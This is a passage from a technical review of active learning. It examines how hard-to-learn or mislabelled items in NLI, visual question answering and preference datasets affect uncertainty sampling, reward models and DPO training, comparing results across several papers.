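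The direction of the changes is better evidence than the size of any one change. Dropout entropy and BALD improved on all four test sets, by about 1.3 points on average. Random choice gained 0.2 points and DAL lost 0.65. One would expect this pattern if hard items had been harming the strategies that seek them out. However, these eight improvements are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because each strategy's four scores come from the same few trained models.

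The effect is also much smaller than in visual question answering, where removing half the pool cut the number of labels needed with least-confidence selection by more than half. Snijders and colleagues removed only a quarter of the pool, and RoBERTa-large does well on SNLI even when examples are chosen at random for labeling.

### Training on each level of difficulty

To find out how hard items affect a model, the researchers trained RoBERTa-large without active learning on 4,000 items of chosen difficulty. They used the same four buckets of map confidence as the visual question answering study, from "easy" to "impossible". Each training set contained equal numbers of items from the buckets listed.

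| Training items | SNLI | ANLI | WANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, medium | 86.0 | 36.9 | 68.3 | 76.2 |
| Easy, medium, hard | 85.0 | 37.8 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Easy, medium, hard, impossible | 79.1 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Medium, hard | 76.3 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 69.8 |
| Hard, impossible | 33.6 | 34.0 | 45.9 | 32.7 |

The scores in the bottom row are at chance level. With three equally common labels, guessing gives about 33 per cent. Nearly half of WANLI's test items have the label "neutral", so a model that always answered "neutral" would do about as well as the 45.9 per cent in that row.

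The second and third rows help show whether impossible items only waste labels or also harm training. Both training sets contain equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items, about 1,330 of each in one and 1,000 of each in the other, which also has 1,000 impossible items. Accuracy on SNLI is 5.9 points lower with the impossible items. Having 3,000 useful items instead of 4,000 should lower accuracy only slightly, because SNLI accuracy barely depends on the number of labels in this range. Most of the drop therefore probably came from the harm done by the impossible items. If so, the break-even ratios worked out earlier were too lenient, because they assumed that unlearnable items have zero value rather than negative value.

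The pattern on ANLI was the opposite. Training on medium and hard items gave the best score, 39.1 per cent, compared with 36.9 per cent for easy and medium items. Adding impossible items did no harm. From results like these, Snijders and colleagues conclude that training data should match the test set in difficulty but should never include impossible items.

The evidence for matching is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average of 54.5 per cent on its two harder test sets, ANLI and WANLI, for training on medium and hard items, the best of any mix. But the two scores, 39.1 and 63.6, average 51.3, below the 52.6 for easy and medium items. Harder training data helped only on ANLI.

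Even on ANLI, difficulty may not explain the result. ANLI has the most difficult items of the three sources, and the paper does not mention balancing the sources within each training set, so a set of medium and hard items probably contained more ANLI pairs than a set of easy and medium ones. Training on ANLI pairs should help on an ANLI test whatever their difficulty. The best score is also only about 6 points above chance, so 4,000 labels taught the model very little about ANLI.

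### What the impossible items were

The impossible items differed by source. In SNLI and WANLI, they often had a wrong label or no clearly correct one. One SNLI pair describes a man sitting in a beached canoe by a lake, then says that a man is sitting outside. The dataset labels this pair neutral, although the second sentence follows from the first. In a debatable pair, a woman takes out her wallet at a vendor's stand, and the dataset labels this as entailing that she is buying something. WANLI labels two near-identical remarks about "right good stock" and "pretty good stock" as a contradiction.

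The ANLI items more often had correct labels and needed several steps of reasoning. In one, a biography says an actress was born in February 1978, and the second text says she was born in the 1980s. The item is correctly labeled contradiction, but the model gave entailment a probability of 0.94. Another passage says the Whitechapel murders took place in or near an impoverished district, and the model wrongly inferred that the victims were impoverished.

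So a model may learn something false from an "impossible" item in SNLI, but something true that it cannot yet use from one in ANLI. This would explain why adding impossible items lowered accuracy on SNLI but not on ANLI. The researchers did not count how many items were of each type. They describe tendencies and print ten examples each from SNLI and WANLI and five from ANLI.

The examples printed in the paper may also differ from the items that used up the label budget. The mapping model gave its wrong answer to the canoe pair a probability of 0.98, and uncertainty sampling skips items with predictions that confident. A model trained on far fewer labels might have been uncertain enough for the pair to be selected, but the paper does not identify which impossible items the strategies chose.

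### Harder test questions

An average over a whole test set can hide that a strategy does worse on easy questions and better on hard ones. Snijders and colleagues therefore trained a separate mapping model on the test items, sorted the items into the same four buckets, and scored each strategy on each bucket. These are the accuracies before any items were removed from the pool, averaged over the four test sets.

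| Test items | Random choice | Dropout entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.8 | 89.1 | 88.0 |
| Medium | 68.1 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Impossible | 15.3 | 18.8 | 17.1 |

The uncertainty-based strategies lost one to three points on easy items and gained two to three on hard ones. The net effect depends on the mix of items in the test set. The losses count for more when most items are easy, as in SNLI.

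The gain on impossible items is less convincing evidence of improvement. Random guessing would get about a third of them right, so a score of 15 per cent means that the model consistently predicts a different label from the one in the dataset. A worse model could score closer to 33 per cent just by answering more erratically. And where the dataset's label is wrong, as with the canoe, matching it is a mistake. More erratic answers would not explain the gain on hard items, because those scores were already above 33 per cent and rose further.

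Removing the low-ranked items from the pool lowered every strategy's score on impossible test items by 0.9 to 2.5 points. On hard items, dropout entropy's score rose from 45.3 to 46.5, while the other strategies' scores changed little or fell. The researchers suggest that, with the worst items gone, uncertainty-based selection picks the next most difficult ones, which the model can learn from.

### The opposite result on WinoGrande

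Swayamdipta and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on single regions of a map, but got nearly the opposite result. Their main dataset was WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences. They trained on a third of it at a time and tested on its validation questions and on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), an older set of similar problems.

| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
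| All items | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with highest map confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Hardest third | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on the hardest third of the data beat training on a random third by 4.6 points on WinoGrande, and training on the most ambiguous third came within a point of using the full dataset. On WSC, both the hardest and the most ambiguous thirds did slightly better than the full dataset, but WSC has only 424 questions, and the hardest third's lead over a random third was about seven questions.

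The pattern also appeared, more weakly, on other datasets. Training on the hardest third of SNLI gave 91.8 per cent accuracy on SNLI's own test set, against 91.3 for a random third and 92.2 for the most ambiguous third. (These are the best of three runs, while the WinoGrande figures are averages.) On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, training on the hardest third beat training on a random third by 0.6 points on ordinary validation items and by 5.0 on items with added distracting sentences.

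None of this reduced the labelling needed, because drawing the map required a label for every item. But the researchers also tested a form of uncertainty sampling that did not use the map. They trained a model on a random 1 per cent of WinoGrande and used it to score the rest. Training on the third it was most uncertain about gave 75.7 per cent accuracy, 2.4 points better than training on a random third. Core-set selection gave 74.2 per cent. Uncertainty sampling therefore worked as intended on a dataset with few hard-to-learn items.

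The model failed to learn from small sets made up only of difficult items. Training on the most ambiguous 25 per cent of WinoGrande, about 10,000 items, went well, but with the most ambiguous 17 per cent, about 6,900 items, the model stayed at chance even after restarts from new random seeds. Training on random subsets did not fail in this way until they were reduced to 1 per cent of the data.

The researchers fixed this by replacing a tenth of the 17 per cent subset with easy items. The model then learned normally and outperformed one trained on a random subset of the same size on WinoGrande, but not on WSC. Replacing too many ambiguous items lowered accuracy again. The researchers leave open how to find the right balance when data are scarce.

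### Why the results differ

The two papers' results differ most on SNLI. RoBERTa-large reached 91.8 per cent after training on the hardest third of SNLI, but only 33.6 per cent after training on hard and impossible items from a pool that was one-third SNLI. Neither paper varied the possible causes one at a time, so the explanations below are inferred from comparing the two.

The findings conflict partly because the papers define "hard" differently. Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the items and took the bottom third. Most of SNLI is easy, so its bottom third, about 183,000 items, must include many that the model learned fairly well. Their error classifier flagged roughly 15,000 items, which would make up only 8 per cent of that third even if they all fell in it. Snijders and colleagues used fixed thresholds, so half of their hardest training set consisted of items with a map confidence below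 0.25.

The labelling budget also matters. Snijders and colleagues used 4,000 items, well below the size at which training on ambiguous WinoGrande items alone failed. Training on their hard and impossible set may therefore have failed completely in part because it never got started, which a few hundred easy items might have prevented. They report that such runs failed outright more often. But a lack of easy items cannot fully explain the failure, since the medium and hard set had none either and training on it still reached 76.3 per cent on SNLI.

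Wrong labels are a likely reason for the rest. WinoGrande has some doubtful labels, but training on its hardest third beat training on a random third by 4.6 points, so the hardest third cannot have been mostly mislabeled. The impossible items from SNLI and WANLI seem to have included far more labeling errors.

Finally, the tests differed. WinoGrande's evaluation set was filtered algorithmically to remove questions that a simple classifier can predict, while Swayamdipta and colleagues chose their training items from the unfiltered data. Training on hard items therefore prepared the model for a hard test. SNLI's test set has no such filter, and training on the hardest third of the data scored only half a point higher there than training on a random third.

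If these inferences are right, hard items are worth labeling when the budget is large enough to include plenty of easy ones, the labels are reliable, and the model will face hard questions in use. Easier items are the better choice when the budget is small, as it usually is in active learning, and the quality of the pool is doubtful.

### Questions that newer models can answer

Whether an item is learnable also depends on the model. The networks in the 2021 visual question answering study failed on questions that required reading text in the image or outside knowledge, but recent models can answer most of these questions.

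TextVQA is a dataset of questions about text in photographs. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Molmo2* that their model with 8 billion parameters scores 85.7 per cent, compared with 78.7 for GPT-5 and 74.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. They warn that test conditions are not always public, so small differences mean little. The smaller model's lead over GPT-5 may partly reflect a better match to the dataset's short answer format.

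The same paper includes the full dataset from which Karamcheti and colleagues made VQA-2. Molmo2 scores 87.0 per cent on its validation questions, whereas the model that Kim and colleagues used in 2021 reached about 63.5 per cent when trained on every label. If outliers are as common among the validation questions as they were in the 2021 pool, Molmo2 must get about half of them right even if all its errors are on outliers, and it probably gets more right. Once a model can answer a question confidently, uncertainty-based selection no longer spends the labelling budget on it.

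The usual test of outside knowledge is OK-VQA, which has about 14,000 questions. One question, about a picture of adults drinking wine, is how old you have to be to do this in Canada. In *Fine-Grained Knowledge Structuring and Retrieval for Visual Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o scored 75.5 per cent without training on the task, and the open model LLaVA-NeXT, with 7 billion parameters, scored 73.3. The best earlier model, which was trained on the task, scored 66.1. Letting GPT-4o look things up added less than two points, so most of the knowledge required was already in the model.

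The scores depend heavily on how answers are marked. *KBE-DME* (2025) reports 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o on a subset of OK-VQA, with another copy of GPT-4o judging whether each response matched the provided answer. *Progressive Multimodal Search and Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports 66.0 per cent for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which had access to Wikipedia and was also judged by a language model. Strict marking probably counts many reasonable answers as wrong, and better models will not fix that part of the problem.

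Sometimes a very small number of labels is enough. *Boosting Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering with Structured Context Reasoning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for GPT-3, an older language model that received the pictures as written captions. It scored 17.1 per cent on OK-VQA with no worked examples, 40.8 with one and 48.0 with sixteen. A single example cannot have taught the model the facts behind thousands of questions, so it must mainly have shown the model what kind of answer to give.

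Small models still struggle with visual question answering. In *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering*, Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a compact network on an OK-VQA subset with about six original questions for each possible answer. It matched the expected answer exactly 29.4 per cent of the time. This rose to 39.4 per cent when Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, supplied relevant facts and guidance on what to look for in the picture. A team labelling data for a network of this size in 2026 could therefore face much the same outliers as in 2021.

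Model size alone does not determine whether hard items help or harm training. In *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction*, Zheng and Zhu (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL, a model with only 3 billion parameters, answer each question 24 times. It gave at least one acceptable answer to about 88 per cent of TextVQA questions and 85 per cent of OK-VQA questions, though the OK-VQA standard was loose and accepted any answer given by at least one of ten people. A model that sometimes produces the right answer is better placed to learn from a label than one that never does, so the remaining 12 to 15 per cent of questions are more likely to be unlearnable.

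*Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 30,000 harder questions that require detailed visual knowledge, such as what a public figure wore at a particular event. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 21 models tested, answered 57.1 per cent correctly without outside sources. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent when the researchers supplied the relevant sentence or picture, so most of the labels must be sound and the models can use the evidence.

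The models lack the particular facts. Supplying the names raised accuracy by about 39 per cent on questions that depend on recognising someone in the picture, but by about 1 per cent on questions whose answer appears only in some other picture. Questions of the second type would be a poor use of labelling effort, because learning what one person wore on one occasion does not help a model answer questions about anyone else. They could be unlearnable outliers in a current model's pool, as lettering questions were in 2021, although nobody has yet tested this on this dataset.

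Larger models answer more of these factual questions correctly before training on the new labels. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 41.9 per cent with 9 billion parameters to 54.2 per cent with 122 billion. A larger model can therefore already answer some of the questions that would use up labels for a smaller model from the same family.

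## Preference pairs that reward models struggle to learn

Some preference pairs stay hard for a reward model no matter how many labels it is trained on. Why they are hard determines whether they waste a labelling budget, as questions about text in images did in visual question answering.

### Why a pair can be hard

People split about evenly when two responses are almost equally good. They may also split because they want different things. For example, some people prefer a blunt comment on an amateur poem and others prefer a kind one, and each person would make the same choice again tomorrow. Other pairs have the wrong label because the labeller misread a response. Sometimes one response is clearly better to people but the reward model can't detect the difference, such as an error in the fourth line of a proof.

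| Pair | Labels from many people | Prediction after training on similar pairs | What one label can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Split about evenly | Near 0.5 | How people weigh the differences between the responses |
| Divided values | Split by taste or belief, in any ratio | The share of people on each side | A little about that share |
| Wrong label | Mostly contradict the recorded label | Confident in the other response | Something false |
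| Undetected difference | Mostly agree | Near 0.5 | The answer to this pair only |

As in ordinary classification, uncertainty sampling mostly skips pairs with wrong labels and picks pairs that people disagree about. If people split 60–40 between a blunt comment and a kind one, even a model that predicts this split exactly has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1, so such pairs stay near the top of the list to label after thousands of labels. A model can't predict each person's choice from the text alone, though it could if it were also given the labeller's identity.

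Because there are only two possible labels, these pairs also lie halfway up the left edge of a dataset map. A model that cannot tell two responses apart gives the correct label a probability near 0.5 in every epoch, at least until it starts to memorise individual pairs. A comparable question in VQA-2, which has thousands of possible answers, would land at the bottom. The bottom-left corner of a preference map should mostly contain pairs for which the model confidently predicts the opposite label. The "impossible" bucket that Karamcheti and colleagues used, with map confidence below 0.25, would therefore miss the pairs most likely to use up a labelling budget.

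### How often labellers disagree

Two people who label the same pair typically agree 60 to 75 per cent of the time, according to *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024), which cites four earlier papers for the range. People guessing at random would agree half the time.

An agreement rate does not reveal why people disagree. At least three quite different pools would produce 75 per cent agreement:

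- Every pair is equally hard, and each labeller picks the more popular response about 85 per cent of the time ($0.854^2 + 0.146^2 \approx 0.75$).
- Half the pairs are obvious to everyone, and the other half are coin flips ($0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$).
- Nobody ever makes a mistake, but 85 per cent of people have one set of values and 15 per cent have the opposite set.

Asking the same people again would help separate these cases, because they would contradict themselves on half of the hard pairs in the second pool and never in the third.

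At 60 per cent agreement, pairs whose labels are coin flips could make up as much as 80 per cent of the pool. The mathematics of comparisons shows that such near-ties are not always useless. If they were as useless as the lettering questions, active learning would be unlikely to beat random selection. For example, if half the pool were useless and a selection rule picked useless pairs 1.5 times as often as chance would, its remaining picks would have to be twice as valuable as random useful pairs to break even, by the formula given earlier.

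### Why a tie can be informative

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) studies a simple reward model. A language model with fixed parameters turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Training adjusts only the weights, $\theta$.

Let $z$ be the first response's features minus the second's. The gap between the two scores is $\theta^\top z$, and under the Bradley-Terry model the probability that a labeller prefers the first response is $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta^\top z)$. Let $y$ be 1 if the labeller does prefer it and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is then $(y-p)z$. Multiplying this vector by its own transpose and averaging over the two possible labels gives the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's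 parameters:

$$I = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)^2\bigr]\,zz^\top = p(1-p)\,zz^\top.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at an exact tie and 0.0475 for a lopsided pair with $p = 0.95$. For the same $z$, one label on the tie is therefore worth about five on the lopsided pair. People's choices respond most to the score gap when the gap is small. Widening it by 0.2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.55 at a tie, but only from 0.95 to 0.96 on the lopsided pair. Although the label on a tie is as random as a coin toss, its probability depends on the same weights that determine the model's predictions for other pairs.

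The other factor, $zz^\top$, depends on how much the responses differ. Suppose the only features are accuracy and brevity, and people weight them equally. If the first response is two points more accurate and two points less brief, then $z = (2, -2)$ and the pair is a tie. A pair with $z = (0.1, -0.1)$, which might be the same answer with a few words changed, is also a tie, but its label carries 1/400 as much information about how people trade accuracy against brevity.

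Entropy ignores $z$ and scores both ties at 1 bit. The disagreement score, BALD, takes the difference into account. If the plausible versions of the model give the score gap a variance of $s^2$, and $s^2$ is small, then

$$\mathrm{BALD} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,s^2,$$

measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Every version of the model gives two near-identical responses nearly identical scores, so $s^2$ is tiny and BALD skips the pair.

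This calculation assumes that one set of weights describes all labellers and that the features contain whatever the labellers respond to. The second assumption can fail when a proof contains an error. Suppose two proofs are worded very differently, one has an error, and the features capture the wording but not the error. The feature difference $z$ is large and the prediction is near 0.5, so the formula rates the pair as highly informative. But the label depends on the error, and the model can only fit it using the wording. Such pairs are the most similar to questions about lettering, because the correct answer is clear but the model is uncertain, and training on the label leaves it just as uncertain about the next proof.

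### A constructed trap for uncertainty sampling

A group of similar near-ties can use up a labelling budget, at least in an artificial pool that Zhao and Jun designed. The pool had 100 pairs with 15 features. In 60 of the pairs, the feature difference had length 1 and the score gap was between 0.61 and 1.00. In the other 40, the feature difference had length 0.15 and the score gap was about 0.045 to 0.09. The feature differences of these 40 pairs all lay in a single plane, so the pairs resembled one another, as collective outliers do. By the formula above, a label on one of the 60 gives 35 to 40 times as much information as a label on one of the 40.

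Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap, concentrated on the 40. Most of the 15 directions in feature space received few labels, so the model remained unsure about many pairs that should have been easy. After 10,048 labels, and again after 20,000, the researchers counted the pairs whose estimated gap was larger than its remaining uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling produced significantly fewer such pairs than the other methods, including random choice.

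Unlike the lettering questions, these pairs are learnable in principle, but they need an impractical number of labels. With a score gap of 0.045, people choose the better response 51.1 per cent of the time. It would take about 7,900 labels on that pair alone to put the majority two standard errors away from an even split. The simulation could ask about a pair repeatedly and get a fresh label each time, whereas a real project usually pays for only one or a few labels per pair. Ranking such a pair correctly also matters little, because a reward model that gets the order wrong is off by almost nothing.

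The experiment shows that the trap is possible, but not how common such groups are in real data, where a prompt might yield dozens of slightly reworded refusals or none.

### Do the hardest pairs harm training?

Most of the evidence on difficult pairs comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO defines an implicit reward. If $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before this training began, the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

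$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. A response earns a high reward if training has made it more probable. DPO feeds the difference between the two rewards into the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the training step after which the reward gap stayed above 0.4. The learning order was much the same across ten runs of each of four models, even with different training data.

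Recording that step takes a lot of compute, so they ranked whole datasets by a measure that needs less. They split the data into random halves, trained a model on each half, and calculated its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses. The average loss had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the learning step.

By this measure, the hardest pairs are those on which the model most confidently contradicts the label, which corresponds to the bottom of a dataset map. A tie has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and a higher loss means that the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. Uncertainty sampling would tend to skip the hardest pairs because it selects near-ties.

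Gao and colleagues' main experiments used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, and two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller one from Argilla. Training on the hardest UltraFeedback pairs lowered the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4 per cent, as judged by a reward model. Models trained on the easiest half of the data did about equally well whether the pairs were shuffled or sorted.

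The share of the data worth keeping rose with model size. On the Argilla data, performance peaked when about 64 per cent of the pairs were kept for a 3-billion-parameter model, 71 per cent for a 7-billion model and 81 per cent for a 14-billion model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity. If so, these pairs are unlearnable only for a given model, as the lettering questions were.

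Their examples partly support this. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance starts to decline, the printed pairs have correct labels but require particular skills. One prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. A 7-billion-parameter model of that period might well be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

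In one of the three hardest pairs, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short line about a ferry trip. The rejected response only adds the punctuation, while the preferred one also describes the coast at length. The researchers say that two of the three labels are wrong.

They nonetheless argue that wrong labels are not the main cause of the harm, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40 per cent of pairs did not help. That test cannot settle this, because if 30 per cent of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70 per cent wrong. A better test used a separate reward model to decide which labels to reverse, but raised the win rate only from 12.5 to 13.1 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 15.5 to 15.9 per cent for Llama-3-8B. These small gains are evidence against wrong labels being the main cause, provided the reward model could recognise them.

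Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the win rate much more, to 28.9 per cent for Mistral and 25.3 per cent for Llama. Some of the gain came from longer answers, which judges tend to favour. The length-corrected win rate rose from 15.1 to 27.1 per cent for Mistral and from 18.2 to 24.9 per cent for Llama.

The filter also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for all four models compared with ordinary DPO. Mistral's score fell from 30.4 to 14.5 per cent, but recovered to 28.6 when the researchers kept the easiest 60 per cent of pairs instead of 50. They attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of mathematical pairs, which are often difficult. The pairs that lower a model's conversation score may therefore also help preserve its mathematical ability.

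### A method that keeps the hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. For each pair, they use a separate language model already trained on preferences to calculate the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. They keep the tenth of the data with the smallest gaps.

The paper presents the selected pairs as borderline ones about which the model is unsure. But the ranking uses the signed gap, so a pair with a gap of −5 comes before one with a gap of 0. If the scoring model contradicts the labels on more than 10 per cent of pairs, the selected tenth consists entirely of such pairs. The paper justifies the selection by noting that DPO learns fastest from small gaps, but this assumes that gaps are never negative. When gaps are negative, the update keeps growing as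 the model contradicts the label more strongly, whether or not the label is right.

Even so, the selected tenth made better training data than a random tenth. This is the most direct evidence here about reward models. Qi and colleagues trained theirs from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known answers. The scores are percentages of pairs the reward model ranked correctly.

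| Training data | Selected tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

The full dataset still gave the best reward model in three of the four cases. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the selected tenth did worse than the random tenth for every dataset except UltraFeedback, a loss that the total scores don't show. The largest gap was on RLHFlow, where the selected tenth scored 69.9 per cent and the random tenth 75.6 per cent.

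Being too selective also hurt. With SHP, the score was 70.6 per cent with the lowest tenth but only 62.8 with the lowest twentieth, which still contained about 19,000 pairs. The most extreme pairs may contain more wrong labels, or a model may need some easier pairs before it can learn from hard ones, as Swayamdipta and colleagues found on WinoGrande.

For DPO, the selected tenth beat the random tenth in win rate on all four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. It also beat the full dataset on all four, but so did the random tenth on three. More data seems to have helped little in this set-up, so beating the full dataset is not a demanding standard.

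In Qi and colleagues' comparison, Gao and colleagues' method did worse than random selection on UltraFeedback. However, Qi and colleagues limited every method to 10 per cent of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues recommend 50 per cent or more and warn that a very small share leaves only the simplest pairs. Training on the easiest half of a dataset may work better than training on all of it, even if training on the easiest tenth works worse than training on a random tenth. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as favouring pairs with low reward-model uncertainty, which is not part of Gao and colleagues' procedure.

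That does not explain why pairs with the lowest signed gaps were good training data in one paper and harmful in the other. The papers used different scoring models and trained different models. Qi and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 already trained on a broad mixture of instructions, which might have made more of the difficult pairs learnable. Training both models on the hardest tenth of pairs by each measure would help settle the question.

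Neither method saves labelling effort, because both need to know which response the labeller preferred before they can rank a pair. Without the label, only the absolute size of the gap is available, and picking the pairs with the smallest absolute gap is uncertainty sampling.

### Small-margin pairs under a different loss

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests near-ties more directly. It counts a pair as hard if language models gave the two responses similar ratings when the dataset was built. About half the pairs in UltraFeedback and in the Argilla data have ratings less than one point apart.

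The researchers divided UltraFeedback's preference pairs into three bands by the difference between the two responses' ratings, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Smaller differences gave worse results. The researchers suggest a cause specific to DPO. When two responses are nearly the same text, making one less probable tends to lower the probability of the other, so training can make both less probable. A reward model does not have this problem because it scores responses rather than generating them.

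Their remedy, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on the pairs with larger differences. For the 7,387 closest pairs, it then ignores the comparison and trains the model to imitate the preferred response (supervised fine-tuning). MixDPO's length-corrected win rate was 14.4 per cent, compared with 9.4 for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, MixDPO did worse, at 16.6 per cent against 20.4. When the researchers raised the cut-off for close pairs from 0.5 to 1.5 points, about half the data counted as close, and the length-corrected win rate fell to 3.8 per cent.

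According to the paper's title, small-margin preferences still matter, but this experiment trains the model to imitate the preferred responses and discards most of the preference information. If both responses in a near-tie are good, either one is a decent example to imitate, so a run that imitated the rejected responses would show how much the label contributed. The method also has no obvious equivalent for reward models, which cannot learn from a single response without a score or a comparison.

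Pang and colleagues also retested Gao and colleagues' filter, with GPT-4.1 as judge. On Llama-3-8B, the filter raised the raw win rate of ordinary DPO from 16.8 to 30.4 per cent but lowered the length-corrected rate from 9.4 to 8.9 per cent. Mistral showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. In this retest, the benefit of removing hard pairs came from longer answers.

### Choosing which pairs to label

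Three papers test rules that choose pairs before anyone has compared them, and they reach different results.

Melo and colleagues trained preference models on summaries of Reddit posts. They drew their pool and starting set from 92,858 pairs with human labels, and tested the models on another 50,719 pairs and on 2,284 pairs of news summaries. They computed the disagreement score with an ensemble of small networks, which used features from a language model with 7 billion parameters.

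Plain BALD did no better than random choice on the Reddit data. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had found the same in 2022 with an ensemble of fully fine-tuned reward models. Reward-model ensembles may estimate their own uncertainty too poorly to guide selection, which could explain both failures without unlearnable pairs.

Melo and colleagues stress a different cause, redundancy. The pool contained only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so each appeared six or seven times on average. Only about 70 per cent of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts that are far from those already chosen, as measured in the language model's feature space. Its batches had almost no repeats until the supply of new prompts ran low. BAL-PM needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random choice to predict the Reddit labels equally well, and 68 per cent fewer on the news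 summaries. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, while BALD still showed no benefit.

BAL-PM uses the same ensemble as BALD, so the ensemble's uncertainty estimates cannot have been useless. The BAL-PM paper also reports that removing the uncertainty term made the method worse. But the success of the bonus is also compatible with collective outliers. If many similar prompts led to pairs that the model could not learn, a rule that discourages similar prompts would pick fewer of those pairs. Counting distinct prompts cannot show whether the bonus helped by avoiding unlearnable pairs or simply by reducing repetition.

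Zhao and Jun also tested their methods on real data, the Anthropic helpful and harmless dataset, with features from a small Gemma 2 model and batches of 50 labels. Their practical rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|,$$

where $D(z)$ is the width of the confidence interval for the score gap and $\hat\theta$ holds the current weights. The score is high when the model could plausibly be wrong about which response people prefer. It falls for near-identical responses, because their interval is narrow, and for pairs whose winner is already clear.

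This rule consistently gave the most accurate reward model over 50 runs. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but later reached similar accuracy. D-optimal design, a method that spreads labels across the feature space, started well and then stalled. Zhao and Jun attribute the pattern to the information each method uses. Uncertainty sampling adapts to the labels it receives but ignores how informative a pair's features could be, while their rule accounts for both. When they used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses, their rule again performed best on average, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

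Uncertainty sampling may have started slowly because near-identical pairs used up the first labels, as in the artificial pool, or because its early estimates were poor, as Lin and Parikh found with small seed sets. It recovered, so any near-identical pairs in this dataset did not hold it back for long.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result for active learning. They used online DPO, in which the language model keeps writing new responses during training and a judge compares them. The judges were reward models and versions of GPT-5, so there were no human labels. The active rule first selected the prompts whose responses had the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap.

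| Judge | Win rate with random pairs | Win rate with active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |

The figures are percentage win rates for Qwen2.5-7B against its starting version on UltraFeedback, averaged over three runs. After active selection, the model performed about as well as it had at the start, and each cycle took 20.2 times as long as with random selection.

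Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern language model already has most of the abilities it needs, so it requires little steering, and that its responses during training are varied enough for a random sample to be informative. Both could explain why active selection brings no gain, but not why it did four to seven points worse. The selection rule is a more likely reason, because it picks pairs with a large reward gap. The model already strongly favours one response in such a pair, so the comparison has low Fisher information. Since the rule avoids near-ties, its failure isn't evidence that near-ties waste labels.

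Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability. With Gemma-2B on the harmlessness data and a weak reward model as judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with active selection. But with Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and the same judge, accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points with random pairs and fell by 9.4 with active selection. Each average covers three runs, so one collapsed run is enough to produce drops as large as these.

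The extra computing time is also a weaker objection when labeling is slow. It came to about three minutes per cycle on one processor, which is a lot when a model supplies the labels in seconds but very little if an expert spends half an hour on each pair.

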